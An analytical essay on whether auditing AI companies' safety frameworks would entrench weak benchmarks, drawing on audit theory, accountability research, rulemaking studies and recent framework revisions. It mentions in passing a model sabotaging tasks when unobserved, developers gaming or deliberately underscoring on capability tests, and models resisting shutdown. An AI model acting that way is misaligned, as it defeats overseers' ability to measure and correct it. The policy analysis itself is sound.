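An auditor can check a test score more easily than an expert judgement, so staff who expect an audit may choose the score even if they think the judgement would be more accurate. If so, audits could do harm before any procedure goes out of date, because the company would adopt a poor method at the start and then find it hard to change.

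### Making work auditable

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the general argument in his 1990s book *The Audit Society*. Auditors mostly check an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, so the organisation rearranges the work to leave evidence for them. A safety team that runs a benchmark leaves a log, a score and a date, while a team that spends an afternoon arguing about whether a model is dangerous leaves little for an auditor to look at.

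In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) adds a motive. He distinguishes primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts are wrong, from secondary risk, the risk that the auditor loses money or reputation when the error comes out. He thinks professions, companies and governments put more and more effort into secondary risk, largely through formal procedures and "auditable trails of documentation". In one of his examples, the references that universities write for students became blander as the writers grew more careful, until employers stopped relying on them and hired consultants to check candidates instead. Every referee was behaving sensibly, so Power doubts that anyone would change course alone.

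The same incentive could affect how an AI company tests its models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous flaw. A fixed benchmark would miss the flaw 70% of the time, while expert red-teaming, in which specialists choose their own ways to try to make the model do harm, would miss it 40% of the time. The company would then release a flawed model 3.5% of the time with the benchmark and 2% with the experts, so expert red-teaming is better for the public.

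Now suppose the manager who chooses the method would receive 2 units of blame if a standard benchmark missed the flaw, but 10 if hand-picked experts missed it. The expected blame is 0.035 × 2 = 0.07 with the benchmark and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 with the experts, so a manager who wants to avoid blame picks the benchmark. The experts would be safer for the manager only if a miss by them brought less than 1.75 times as much blame as a miss by the benchmark.

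Power diagnoses a loss of good judgement in organisations but doesn't try to measure it. His lecture starts from what he calls an impressionistic look through twenty years of accountancy magazines. He was less sweeping in *Artefacts of risk management* (2016), which describes staff as sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing to "a logic of auditability". Whether AI safety staff would succumb depends on how people behave when they know they'll have to explain themselves, which psychologists have studied for decades.

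### When does accountability improve judgement?

In the standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that having to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People become more careful and self-critical if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to justify it, and if they don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience knows the subject, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decided than what they decided. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it.

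An earlier experiment shows both the benefit and the harm. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including the death penalty. They told some participants that their answers would be confidential. The others expected to have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others did so afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1, for a one-sided view, to 7, for a view that connected many considerations.

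| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know raised people's scores by about half a point if they had not yet committed themselves, and lowered them by a quarter of a point if they had. Those who wrote their thoughts first also adjusted their opinions to suit the listener. Their opinions averaged 5.5 for a liberal audience, 4.8 for no audience and 4.4 for a conservative one, on a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal.

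These effects are modest, and discussing politics with a stranger is very different from being audited, but the timing seems relevant. A company that has published its safety framework is like the participants who took a stand first. If an auditor then asks about a weak threshold, staff may put their effort into defending it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people who have to answer for something they can't undo become "more extreme and more rigid". An auditor would probably get more honest thinking by asking while the company is still choosing its tests.

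Results with professionals are mixed. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators judged a case from incomplete and conflicting information. Accountability made them remember the information more accurately and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with staff from advertising agencies, accountability could instead lead people to emphasise the information most acceptable to those they answered to, rather than the most accurate. The advertising staff probably had a clearer idea than the regulators of what their audience wanted, and an AI developer audited against a published checklist would know very clearly what its auditor wanted.

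### How often do managers protect themselves?

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about what they call defensive decisions, in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another for self-protection. The paper's opening example is a manager who has already made a decision but hires consultants to have someone to blame if things go wrong. A company could use a well-known benchmark, or an auditor, in the same way.

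On average, the managers said 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Four fifths admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half had been. These figures could easily be too low. The managers were reporting on themselves, and senior staff had to pass the survey to their subordinates, so those with the most to hide may not have forwarded it. The survey also covered a single organisation, and bureaucrats may be more defensive than people at a young technology company.

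The reasons they gave don't fit Power's account very well. Of the usable examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. Most managers did not consider legal consequences important. Managers whose teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions, but the correlation was moderate (−0.31) and doesn't establish which caused which.

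If AI companies are similar, a manager may choose an easy benchmark mainly to avoid an argument with colleagues who want to release the model. An auditor could then help, but only if the auditor knows enough to ask why the company hadn't used the harder benchmark, because the manager could then tell those colleagues to expect that question.

The cost of defensive decisions is also hard to measure. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated that the opportunities lost to such decisions equalled 10.8% of annual revenue at the organisation they studied, but they describe this as a first estimate. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for safety testing.

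### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

One advantage of fixed benchmarks is that anyone with the questions and the model can rerun one and get nearly the same score. Another is that a regulator can compare two companies that used the same benchmark. Expert red-teaming results are much harder to reproduce or compare, because a second team would try different attacks. If five specialists spend two weeks attacking a model and find nothing, the model may be safe, or the specialists may have been tired, inexperienced or unlucky.

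Red-teamers can follow up a surprise. If a model refuses a dangerous request but answers when someone splits it into harmless-looking parts, an expert will notice and try the same trick elsewhere, whereas a benchmark will detect the problem only if its designer anticipated it. Attackers, like red-teamers, aren't restricted to a list of questions.

A compliance reviewer who audits red-teaming can mostly check how many experts the company hired, what degrees they had and how many hours they worked. These records don't show whether the experts were good at red-teaming. If the company's control framework requires 200 hours of it, a manager could comply with 200 hours of uninspired work, but would have trouble getting credit for 50 excellent hours. The danger is therefore that audits will turn red-teaming into something like a benchmark, with a fixed script and a fixed number of attempts, more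 than that they will eliminate it.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, discusses a similar problem in intelligence agencies. An agency can hold its analysts accountable for following a sound process or for getting the right answer. The paper reports the worry that process accountability can "readily ossify into bureaucratic rituals", with analysts spending their energy on looking rigorous. Accountability for outcomes lets people find their own methods, but they can game it. When the food company Heinz paid bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year, managers shifted shipments and payments between years to show steady growth, which hurt the company.

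Neither kind of accountability is obviously better, and Tetlock and Mellers recommend experimenting with mixtures. AI companies can't rely on outcomes alone, because the disasters they want to prevent are rare and too harmful to wait for. They could still record whether smaller predictions turn out to be right. If a red team reports that it could not get past a model's safeguards, and outsiders do so a month later, that counts against the red team. After a few years, an auditor would have some evidence about whose judgement to trust, which is more useful than a record of hours worked.

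Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability can't remove errors that come from poor information. Unless it improves people's analysis or evidence, it can only change which mistakes they make. Companies will raise more false alarms if auditors criticise them only for missing dangers, and will miss more dangers if auditors criticise them only for delays.

### xAI's cut-off for lying

xAI tried the simplest kind of rule, a numerical cut-off on one benchmark. Its February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders. The full version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out in August. Under it, a model could be deployed only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that finds out what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure.

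A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the result did not currently pose serious concerns because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But a critic pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework had no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

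The rule was also a poor one. The same critic argues in the newsletter edition of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals of its own with disastrous results. A model that tells the truth in MASK's scenarios might still sabotage a task when it thinks nobody is watching. If the critic is right, the rule xAI broke gave the public very little protection.

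A compliance reviewer would have been right to record a breach. But the company's easiest response would be to train the next model to do better on MASK, which could improve the score without making the model much safer. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a dishonesty rate.) There is no evidence that xAI aimed for that number. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from a score slightly over the limit.

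xAI chose a bad metric with no auditor involved, so the case doesn't show that audits lead companies to choose bad metrics. It does show why people like numerical rules, since outsiders could see at once that 71.9 is more than 50. If the framework had required only that xAI judge a model acceptably honest before releasing it, the company could have released the same model without breaking any rule. xAI replaced the document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) at the end of 2025.

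### A judgement "more subjective than we would like"

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Its automated tests were no longer informative, so the company had to rely on judgement and make assessments it described as "more subjective than we would like".

A mechanical rule would have been easier to defend than judgement. Anthropic could have promised to treat the threshold as crossed whenever a model passed all the tests meant to rule that out. This would have been more cautious, and it would have protected the company against the suspicion that it had reached the convenient answer. That suspicion is reasonable, given Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. But the rule might have required expensive safeguards because a model had passed tests that everyone knew were too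 easy.

Anthropic reduced how much depended on its judgement of whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports examine the risk that a model will act against the people it works for. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic had to do much of the work whatever it decided about Opus 4.6. Staff therefore had less reason to talk themselves into a favourable answer. Someone still had to decide whether a model was "clearly" more capable than Opus 4.5, but that is a much easier question.

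This approach works when the safeguard imposes little burden. An unnecessary report takes only some staff time, but an unnecessary pause in development would be a much greater burden.

Outsiders can also audit a judgement, if they know enough. METR asked whether the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report supported the conclusion, whereas a reviewer with a checklist would have confirmed only that Anthropic carried out the survey. METR's approach took far more expertise than reading off a score, and few organisations could do it.

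### The dispute over perplexity

An OpenAI proposal would give a single number, perplexity, a much bigger role. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki.

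Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

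The calculation appeals to auditors because it is automatic and needs no expert graders. It can also keep measuring improvement after models have reached full marks on an exam. Companies that don't trust each other need a measure that leaves little to argue about, and no company would accept a limit that depended on a rival's opinion of its model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if it were used. The last two points are connected because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much more useful, or more dangerous, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to its perplexity limit could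 stop improving prediction and put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead, so its models would keep getting more capable while staying within the limit.

A capability limit would also give companies a reason to score badly on a benchmark, where they normally want to score well. They could, for example, leave out training data that resembles the test passages. An auditor could then confirm the score precisely without learning how capable the model was. Even if companies didn't game the test, comparing models would need care, because models divide text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict.

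Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor and has an interest in which measure the companies choose. But he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, and his objection about reinforcement learning is convincing regardless of who makes it. Perplexity might still be a useful warning sign alongside other tests, with a sudden improvement prompting a closer look. Using it alone to decide whether a company may continue would be much riskier.

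### Should auditors choose their own methods?

One response is to let auditors choose the tests instead of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process but leave the specific methods to the auditor, who could also change the scope as problems emerge. Auditors would set their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's. An auditor with this freedom could have ignored MASK when assessing Grok Code Fast 1 and tested whether the model tried to get around restrictions while writing code.

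The psychological research gives some support to this idea. A company that doesn't know which test is coming is more like the participants who didn't know their listener's views, and it has more reason to look for its own weaknesses. It also can't train its model for the test. But results are harder to compare if every auditor uses different methods, and a company that does badly can blame the auditor's choice.

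Brundage and colleagues want to keep some of the advantages of fixed methods. They recommend making audit procedures automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and protecting the criteria against gaming. These aims conflict to some extent, because companies can prepare for a fully published test. An auditor could partly reconcile them by publishing how the test works but sharing the questions only with a second auditor, who could repeat the test. Companies would also be able to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions.

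Auditors given this freedom may not use it. Power's argument about secondary risk began with auditors, and an AI auditor who misses a dangerous model will be much more comfortable if they used the same tests as everyone else. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. That should deter careless or overly friendly auditors, but it could also frighten good ones into using standard methods. Some US companies suspected that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar effect.

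The legal protection for good-faith auditing recommended in the paper might help, but it depends on auditors following established best practices, which could pull them back towards the standard tests. Power's remedy was for the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong, though he admitted that this may seem very idealistic. A more practical version would be for inspectors to ask whether an auditor had good reasons for choosing a method at the time, even if the method was unusual or failed.

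## What has research found about organisations that work under audit?

Some researchers have followed organisations for years and counted their patents, their failures or the rules they issued, whereas experiments and surveys capture people's choices at one moment. None of these organisations was an AI developer, but many had to follow procedures that outsiders checked.

### Quality certificates and new ideas

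ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality. A firm that wants a certificate writes down its procedures, and an outside auditor checks whether staff follow them. The auditor doesn't judge the quality of the product, so the process is much like a compliance review of a safety framework.

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, followed paint and photography firms over 20 years and compared their ISO 9000 certificates with their patents. They sorted the patents by how far each one built on knowledge the firm already had. Firms that did more process management took out more patents that built heavily on existing knowledge, and these made up a larger share of their total. They suggest that standard routines reduce variation and also influence which new ideas a firm picks. A documented process suits a slightly better film more than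 it would have suited an early digital camera, because staff can predict the cost of a small improvement and measure the result.

The share of familiar patents can rise without a fall in new ideas. If a firm goes from 10 familiar patents and 10 exploratory ones to 15 and 10, its familiar share rises from 50% to 60%, but it has as many exploratory patents as before. Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, gives more reason for concern. In the decade when photography moved from film to digital and ISO 9000 spread through the industry, more process management was associated with a weaker response to digital technology.

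Neither study was an experiment, and managers who like predictable results may both seek a certificate and prefer safe research, without one causing the other. The studies also used certificates to measure process management in general, so they can't separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the procedures. Firms can also change course. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even General Electric, long the best-known champion of the quality method Six Sigma, sought more exploratory innovation.

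The evidence in favour of certificates comes from *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), a study of nearly 1,000 companies in California. It matched companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard auditors use for certification, with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

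Matching can account only for differences that researchers can see. Managers who seek a certificate probably expect their company to last, and some large customers buy only from certified suppliers, so the certificate may have brought in orders without improving the work. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that auditing a company's procedures generally cripples its business. Both sets of results could easily be right, since a firm can get better at its existing work while becoming slower to take up new work.

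### The ossification of American rulemaking

Unlike firms that choose to seek ISO certificates, US federal agencies can't opt out of court review of their rules. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), first applied the word "ossification" to agency rulemaking at a Duke University conference in 1990. According to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), Elliott later said the medical metaphor probably came from being married to a medical student at the time. The law professor Thomas McGarity then made the word famous.

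To issue most rules, an agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. The law let courts strike down arbitrary rules. From about 1970, some courts began to take what they called a "hard look", demanding detailed reasons, a serious response to comments and a strong justification for any departure from past decisions. Presidents and Congress also required economic analyses. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that all this had made rulemaking so rigid that agencies were starting to look for ways to avoid it.

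The argument parallels the worry about AI audits. Most specialists accepted it, and some wanted to abolish judicial review of rules, although hardly anyone had tested whether the effect was real.

Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis using every rule that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. The department manages national parks, endangered species, mining and relations with Native American tribes. Assistants matched the proposals to 2,718 final rules. If the thesis was right, then after 1975 the department should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals, taken longer to finish rules, and made more policy through informal documents.

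| Measure | Before 1976 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules per year (counting from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Only the prediction about delay came true. It took about two years instead of one for 90% of the rules to come out, but only seventeen took five years or more. The department showed no sign of switching to press releases, internal orders or other informal documents.

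Some of the extra time went into better explanations. In a typical rule from 1959, the agency stated little more than that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986, the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words in response to comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. Some of the delay also came from inside the department. Officials interviewed in 2010 complained about its lawyers, whose office some rule writers called a "black hole" because drafts could disappear into it for months or years.

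Nearly nine tenths of the rise in output came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to decide which species to protect under a new law. Excluding that agency, output rose by only about 9%, from roughly 46 rules a year to 50. Congress may have demanded more rules, and nobody knows how many the department would have issued under lighter scrutiny.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) raises a more serious objection, which is that the Interior study measures time only from the publication of a proposal. Agencies do much of the work before then because they expect a court to examine it. In a study of 90 EPA rules, the period before the proposal averaged four years and the period after it one and a half. Pierce infers that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years in total. This inference is weak, since an air pollution standard needs far more preparation than a change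 to hunting rules, but the Interior study clearly missed part of the delay. Pierce adds that the courts had already made rulemaking difficult before 1975, so comparing the years before and after that date proves little.

Pierce also says that ossification was only ever a problem for the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, and admits that supporters of the theory, Pierce included, had described the problem too broadly. McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, similarly concedes that the process works reasonably well for routine rules and even for many that the government classes as major. Their claim is therefore limited to "high stakes" rules, where companies will spend heavily to fight the agency.

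The narrower claim may be right, but the evidence is mixed. Legal Planet's *Sidestepping Regulatory Ossification* (2019) cites research by Davis Noll and Revesz which found that significant rules took four years on average, plus another year for court review. But Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), which covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found little support for the ossification thesis. Economically significant rules were no more likely than others to be delayed, although this study also measured time from the proposal. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a comparison of US states in which party politics affected the pace of rulemaking and procedural hurdles did not. It also describes a study of ten federal agencies, nine of which took less than two years on average.

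The scholars who believed in ossification had good reason to think that R and J, the costs of rework and justification in the earlier inequality, had gone up, and they were mostly right. They hadn't shown that the total cost now exceeded B, the benefit of acting, and for most rules at the Interior Department it apparently didn't. The argument that audits will freeze AI safety procedures is at the same stage, because the costs are real but nobody has measured them against the benefits. A convincing account of incentives is poor evidence of how often a company will shelve an improvement.

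### Do agencies go back and fix old rules?

Revising an old rule differs somewhat from writing a new one, and revision is what matters for safety frameworks. McGarity told the Senate that once an agency has suffered through writing a rule, it has "every incentive to leave well enough alone". The law requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely finished a review unless a lawsuit forced it to.

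*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), by Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues, found that agencies commonly revise their rules. The researchers traced 183 rules from the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator, and counted 462 revisions, about two and a half per rule. Agencies had revised most of the rules at least once, often without being ordered to, and had begun some revisions before the original rule took effect.

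A count of revisions doesn't show whether agencies fixed the parts of their rules that most needed fixing. Much of the pressure for revisions came from the companies that had to obey the rules, and agencies often made changes without inviting public comment. Wagner and colleagues worry that the process favours well-organised groups over the general public. Plenty of people ask for a revision when a rule is too strict for industry, but there may be nobody with influence asking to strengthen a rule that has become too weak. An old rule can therefore have a long list of amendments and still contain a weak requirement.

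Nielson (2023) argues that "sticky" rules can also be valuable, because an agency's promises are more believable when it can't change its rules quickly. A company making a ten-year investment cares whether the rule will last ten years. Safety frameworks are promises too, and a developer deciding whether to hold back a model would want to know that a rival couldn't drop its own commitment next month.

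### Why safety work piles up

Research on workplace safety is more pessimistic about removing old procedures. In 2018, the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for the "accumulation of safety procedures, documents, roles and activities" (quoted by RMIT, an Australian university) that do nothing to make the work itself safer. Clutter builds up when procedures are duplicated, such as two forms that collect the same information, when rules for one dangerous job spread to every job, and when instructions are more detailed than anyone needs.

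Safety activities accumulate because they are easier to add than to remove. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a page from a seller of safety software, quotes the researchers as finding that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Removing one is harder because it is nearly impossible to prove that a form has never prevented an accident. Attempts to simplify can also create more work. For example, if a manager merges five short checklists into one long one, everybody has to fill in all of it.

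More recent research on construction found the same pattern. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, describes firms that responded to serious accidents with blanket requirements, even for work that didn't carry the same risk. Some practices depended on bad assumptions, such as that the rate of all recordable injuries is a guide to the risk of serious ones. Others were out of date. One safety coordinator said a generic policy "does not match what we actually do now".

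That coordinator knew the policy was outdated, which is one condition for ossification. But the researchers attribute the survival of such practices to habit, and the coordinator's colleagues had already changed how they worked without updating the document. An auditor might even have helped by noticing the mismatch. The research is also mostly descriptive. It explains well how clutter grows, but it doesn't measure how much of it external auditors cause, or how many accidents would have happened without the paperwork.

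### The password rule that outlived its evidence

Regular password changes are the best-documented case of an audited practice persisting despite evidence against it. For decades, many organisations made their staff choose a new password every 60 or 90 days so that a thief with a stolen password could use it only until it expired.

In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested whether forced password changes keep out someone who knows an old password. They used old passwords from more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made users change them every three months. People tended to make small, predictable changes, such as adding one to a number at the end. Given an earlier password, the researchers' program could find a later one within seconds in 41% of cases if it could test guesses on its own computer. For 17% of accounts, about five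 guesses at the login page were enough. The study covered only one university, and the rule did hinder the program in the remaining cases, but a thief with an old password could often have quickly regained access.

Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot approached the problem mathematically in 2015. Suppose an attacker can try all N possible passwords. If the password never changes, the attack is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new random password after every single guess, each guess has a 1/N chance, and the probability of success after N guesses is

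1 − (1 − 1/N)^N

which is about 63% when N is large. Even changing passwords absurdly often therefore leaves this attacker with better than even odds, and real users change them far less often and far less randomly.

In 2017, NIST changed its digital identity guidelines to say that organisations should not make people change passwords at regular intervals, and should force a change only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not", making this a requirement for anyone claiming to follow the guidelines.

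Between those dates, *Security baseline (FINAL) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* dropped password expiry from Microsoft's recommended settings. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft removes password expiration policy Windows 10* quotes Microsoft's Aaron Margosis calling expiry "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value". Changing a password achieves nothing unless someone has stolen it, in which case waiting weeks for it to expire is far too slow.

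Margosis also explained that Microsoft intended its baselines partly as guidance for auditors, and that organisations often measured compliance by counting how many of their settings differed from the baseline. The old baseline set password expiry at 60 days. An organisation with much better defences, such as a second login step and a list of banned passwords, might sensibly choose 365 days or no expiry, but it could then lose marks in an audit and have to go back to 60. Microsoft deleted the setting without recommending another number, so that organisations could choose for themselves without contradicting the baseline. Anthropic did something similar when it stopped naming its tests in advance.

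The payment card industry moved more slowly. Its security standard applies to businesses that handle card data, many of which need an outside assessor to confirm compliance. Until 2024, businesses could still follow a version that required staff with access to card systems to change their passwords every 90 days. Version 4.0, published in 2022, limits the rule to accounts protected only by a password, and lets businesses instead analyse the security of those accounts continuously and restrict access when something looks wrong. For several years, then, NIST could have been advising a company to drop the rule while a card assessor required the company to keep it.

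Password expiry comes close to a full case of ossification. Security staff had good evidence that the practice was outdated, better protections existed, and Microsoft described how an audit could stop an organisation from switching. But nobody seems to have counted how many organisations kept password expiry because of auditors, and many must have kept it out of habit. The card industry's caution was also partly justified. A business that dropped expiry without replacing it would have had slightly less protection, and the 2022 version sensibly requires the business to do something else first.

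### How far do these results carry over to AI developers?

The ISO research probably applies differently to different teams in an AI company. Staff who install security patches, keep access logs or report incidents do repetitive work, and they may benefit from documented procedures much as the Californian companies seem to have. Evaluation teams are more like the photography firms' research departments. They must think of dangers nobody has tested for, and a process that rewards small improvements to existing tests could draw them away from this. But the photography results built up over many years, and the oldest AI safety framework is only three years old.

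The rulemaking research fits AI audits best, although a court can cancel an agency's rule, while most AI auditors can currently only publish criticism. If Pierce is right that review mainly slows high-stakes decisions, a company should be able to replace one biology test with another fairly quickly but struggle to change a threshold that could stop a release. Anthropic's history fits this reasonably well, since it changed a footnote within weeks but took a year over its big rewrite. Pierce's point about the missing years also applies, because the public dates of framework versions show when a company finished a revision but not when somebody first wanted it. Holden Karnofsky's account of the year Anthropic spent on its rewrite is a rare exception.

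The findings on revision are more worrying for AI developers than for federal agencies. An agency revises its rules under pressure from the companies it regulates, but an AI developer writes its own framework and is also the one inconvenienced by it. A developer would probably revise often, and loosen rules that are too strict sooner than it tightens rules that are too weak.

Safety clutter seems likely to build up at AI companies much as it did at construction firms. OpenAI's second framework document and its new monitoring system may both be worthwhile, but the construction firms also had a reason for each requirement when they added it. Clutter would do the most damage if it took up the time of the few people who can design a better test.

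The password case would repeat itself in AI only if a standard shared by many companies named a specific test or number, and auditors checked companies against it item by item. AI has no such standard yet, though the minimum internal standards promised under the White House accord could be a first step if they name particular tests. An outdated AI test could also be harder to remove than password expiry was. The password researchers could publish their data for anyone to check, but a company that finds its bioweapons test useless may not be able to show outsiders the questions. The studies here contain little about nuclear power, medicines and banking, which have formal rules for changing audited procedures.

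## How often are frameworks loosened instead, and would an audit notice?

If developers loosen strict rules sooner than they tighten weak ones, the framework versions they have published since the start of 2025 should show it. The table lists the main changes at four companies. "Disputed" means that a change loosens some parts of the framework and tightens others, or that its effect is debatable. A redline is a copy of the text with every change marked.

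| Date | Developer and version | Change | Direction | How the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Disputed | Changelog |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | Looser | Announcement |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Stopped tracking persuasion | Looser | Announcement |
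| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Covered misaligned models in internal use | Tighter | Announcement |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Changelog and redline |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation | Tighter | Announcement |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Disputed | Announcement, no redline |
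| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Chose the more demanding reading of its AI research threshold | Disputed | Changelog and redline |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added earlier thresholds and stronger security | Tighter | Note added to an old announcement |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added a second condition for reassessing updated models | Looser | New text |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tighter | Changelog and redline |
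| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Reworded its threshold for novel weapons | Disputed | Changelog and redline |
| By June 2026 | Meta | Weakened its pause pledge; described threats in more detail | Disputed | New text |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrowed its AI research threshold; changed who sees full Risk Reports | Disputed | Changelog |

Four of these changes loosened a framework, four tightened one and six are disputed. These counts don't show steady loosening, but the changes aren't equally important. Most of the tightening added a risk to monitor or a review to carry out, while the loosening mostly removed things that could have delayed a release.

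### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI used to say that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The clause on rivals is a real loosening, because a careless competitor can now lower the standard OpenAI has to meet. OpenAI attached conditions to this clause, including that it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

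OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that people could use a model to manipulate others on a large scale. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that terms of service would be a weak safeguard against a model that met the old "Critical" threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

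Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. It also developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Another leading company was just starting to test for the category, so it was evidently not obsolete.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted soon after the revision, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the prominent coverage of misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

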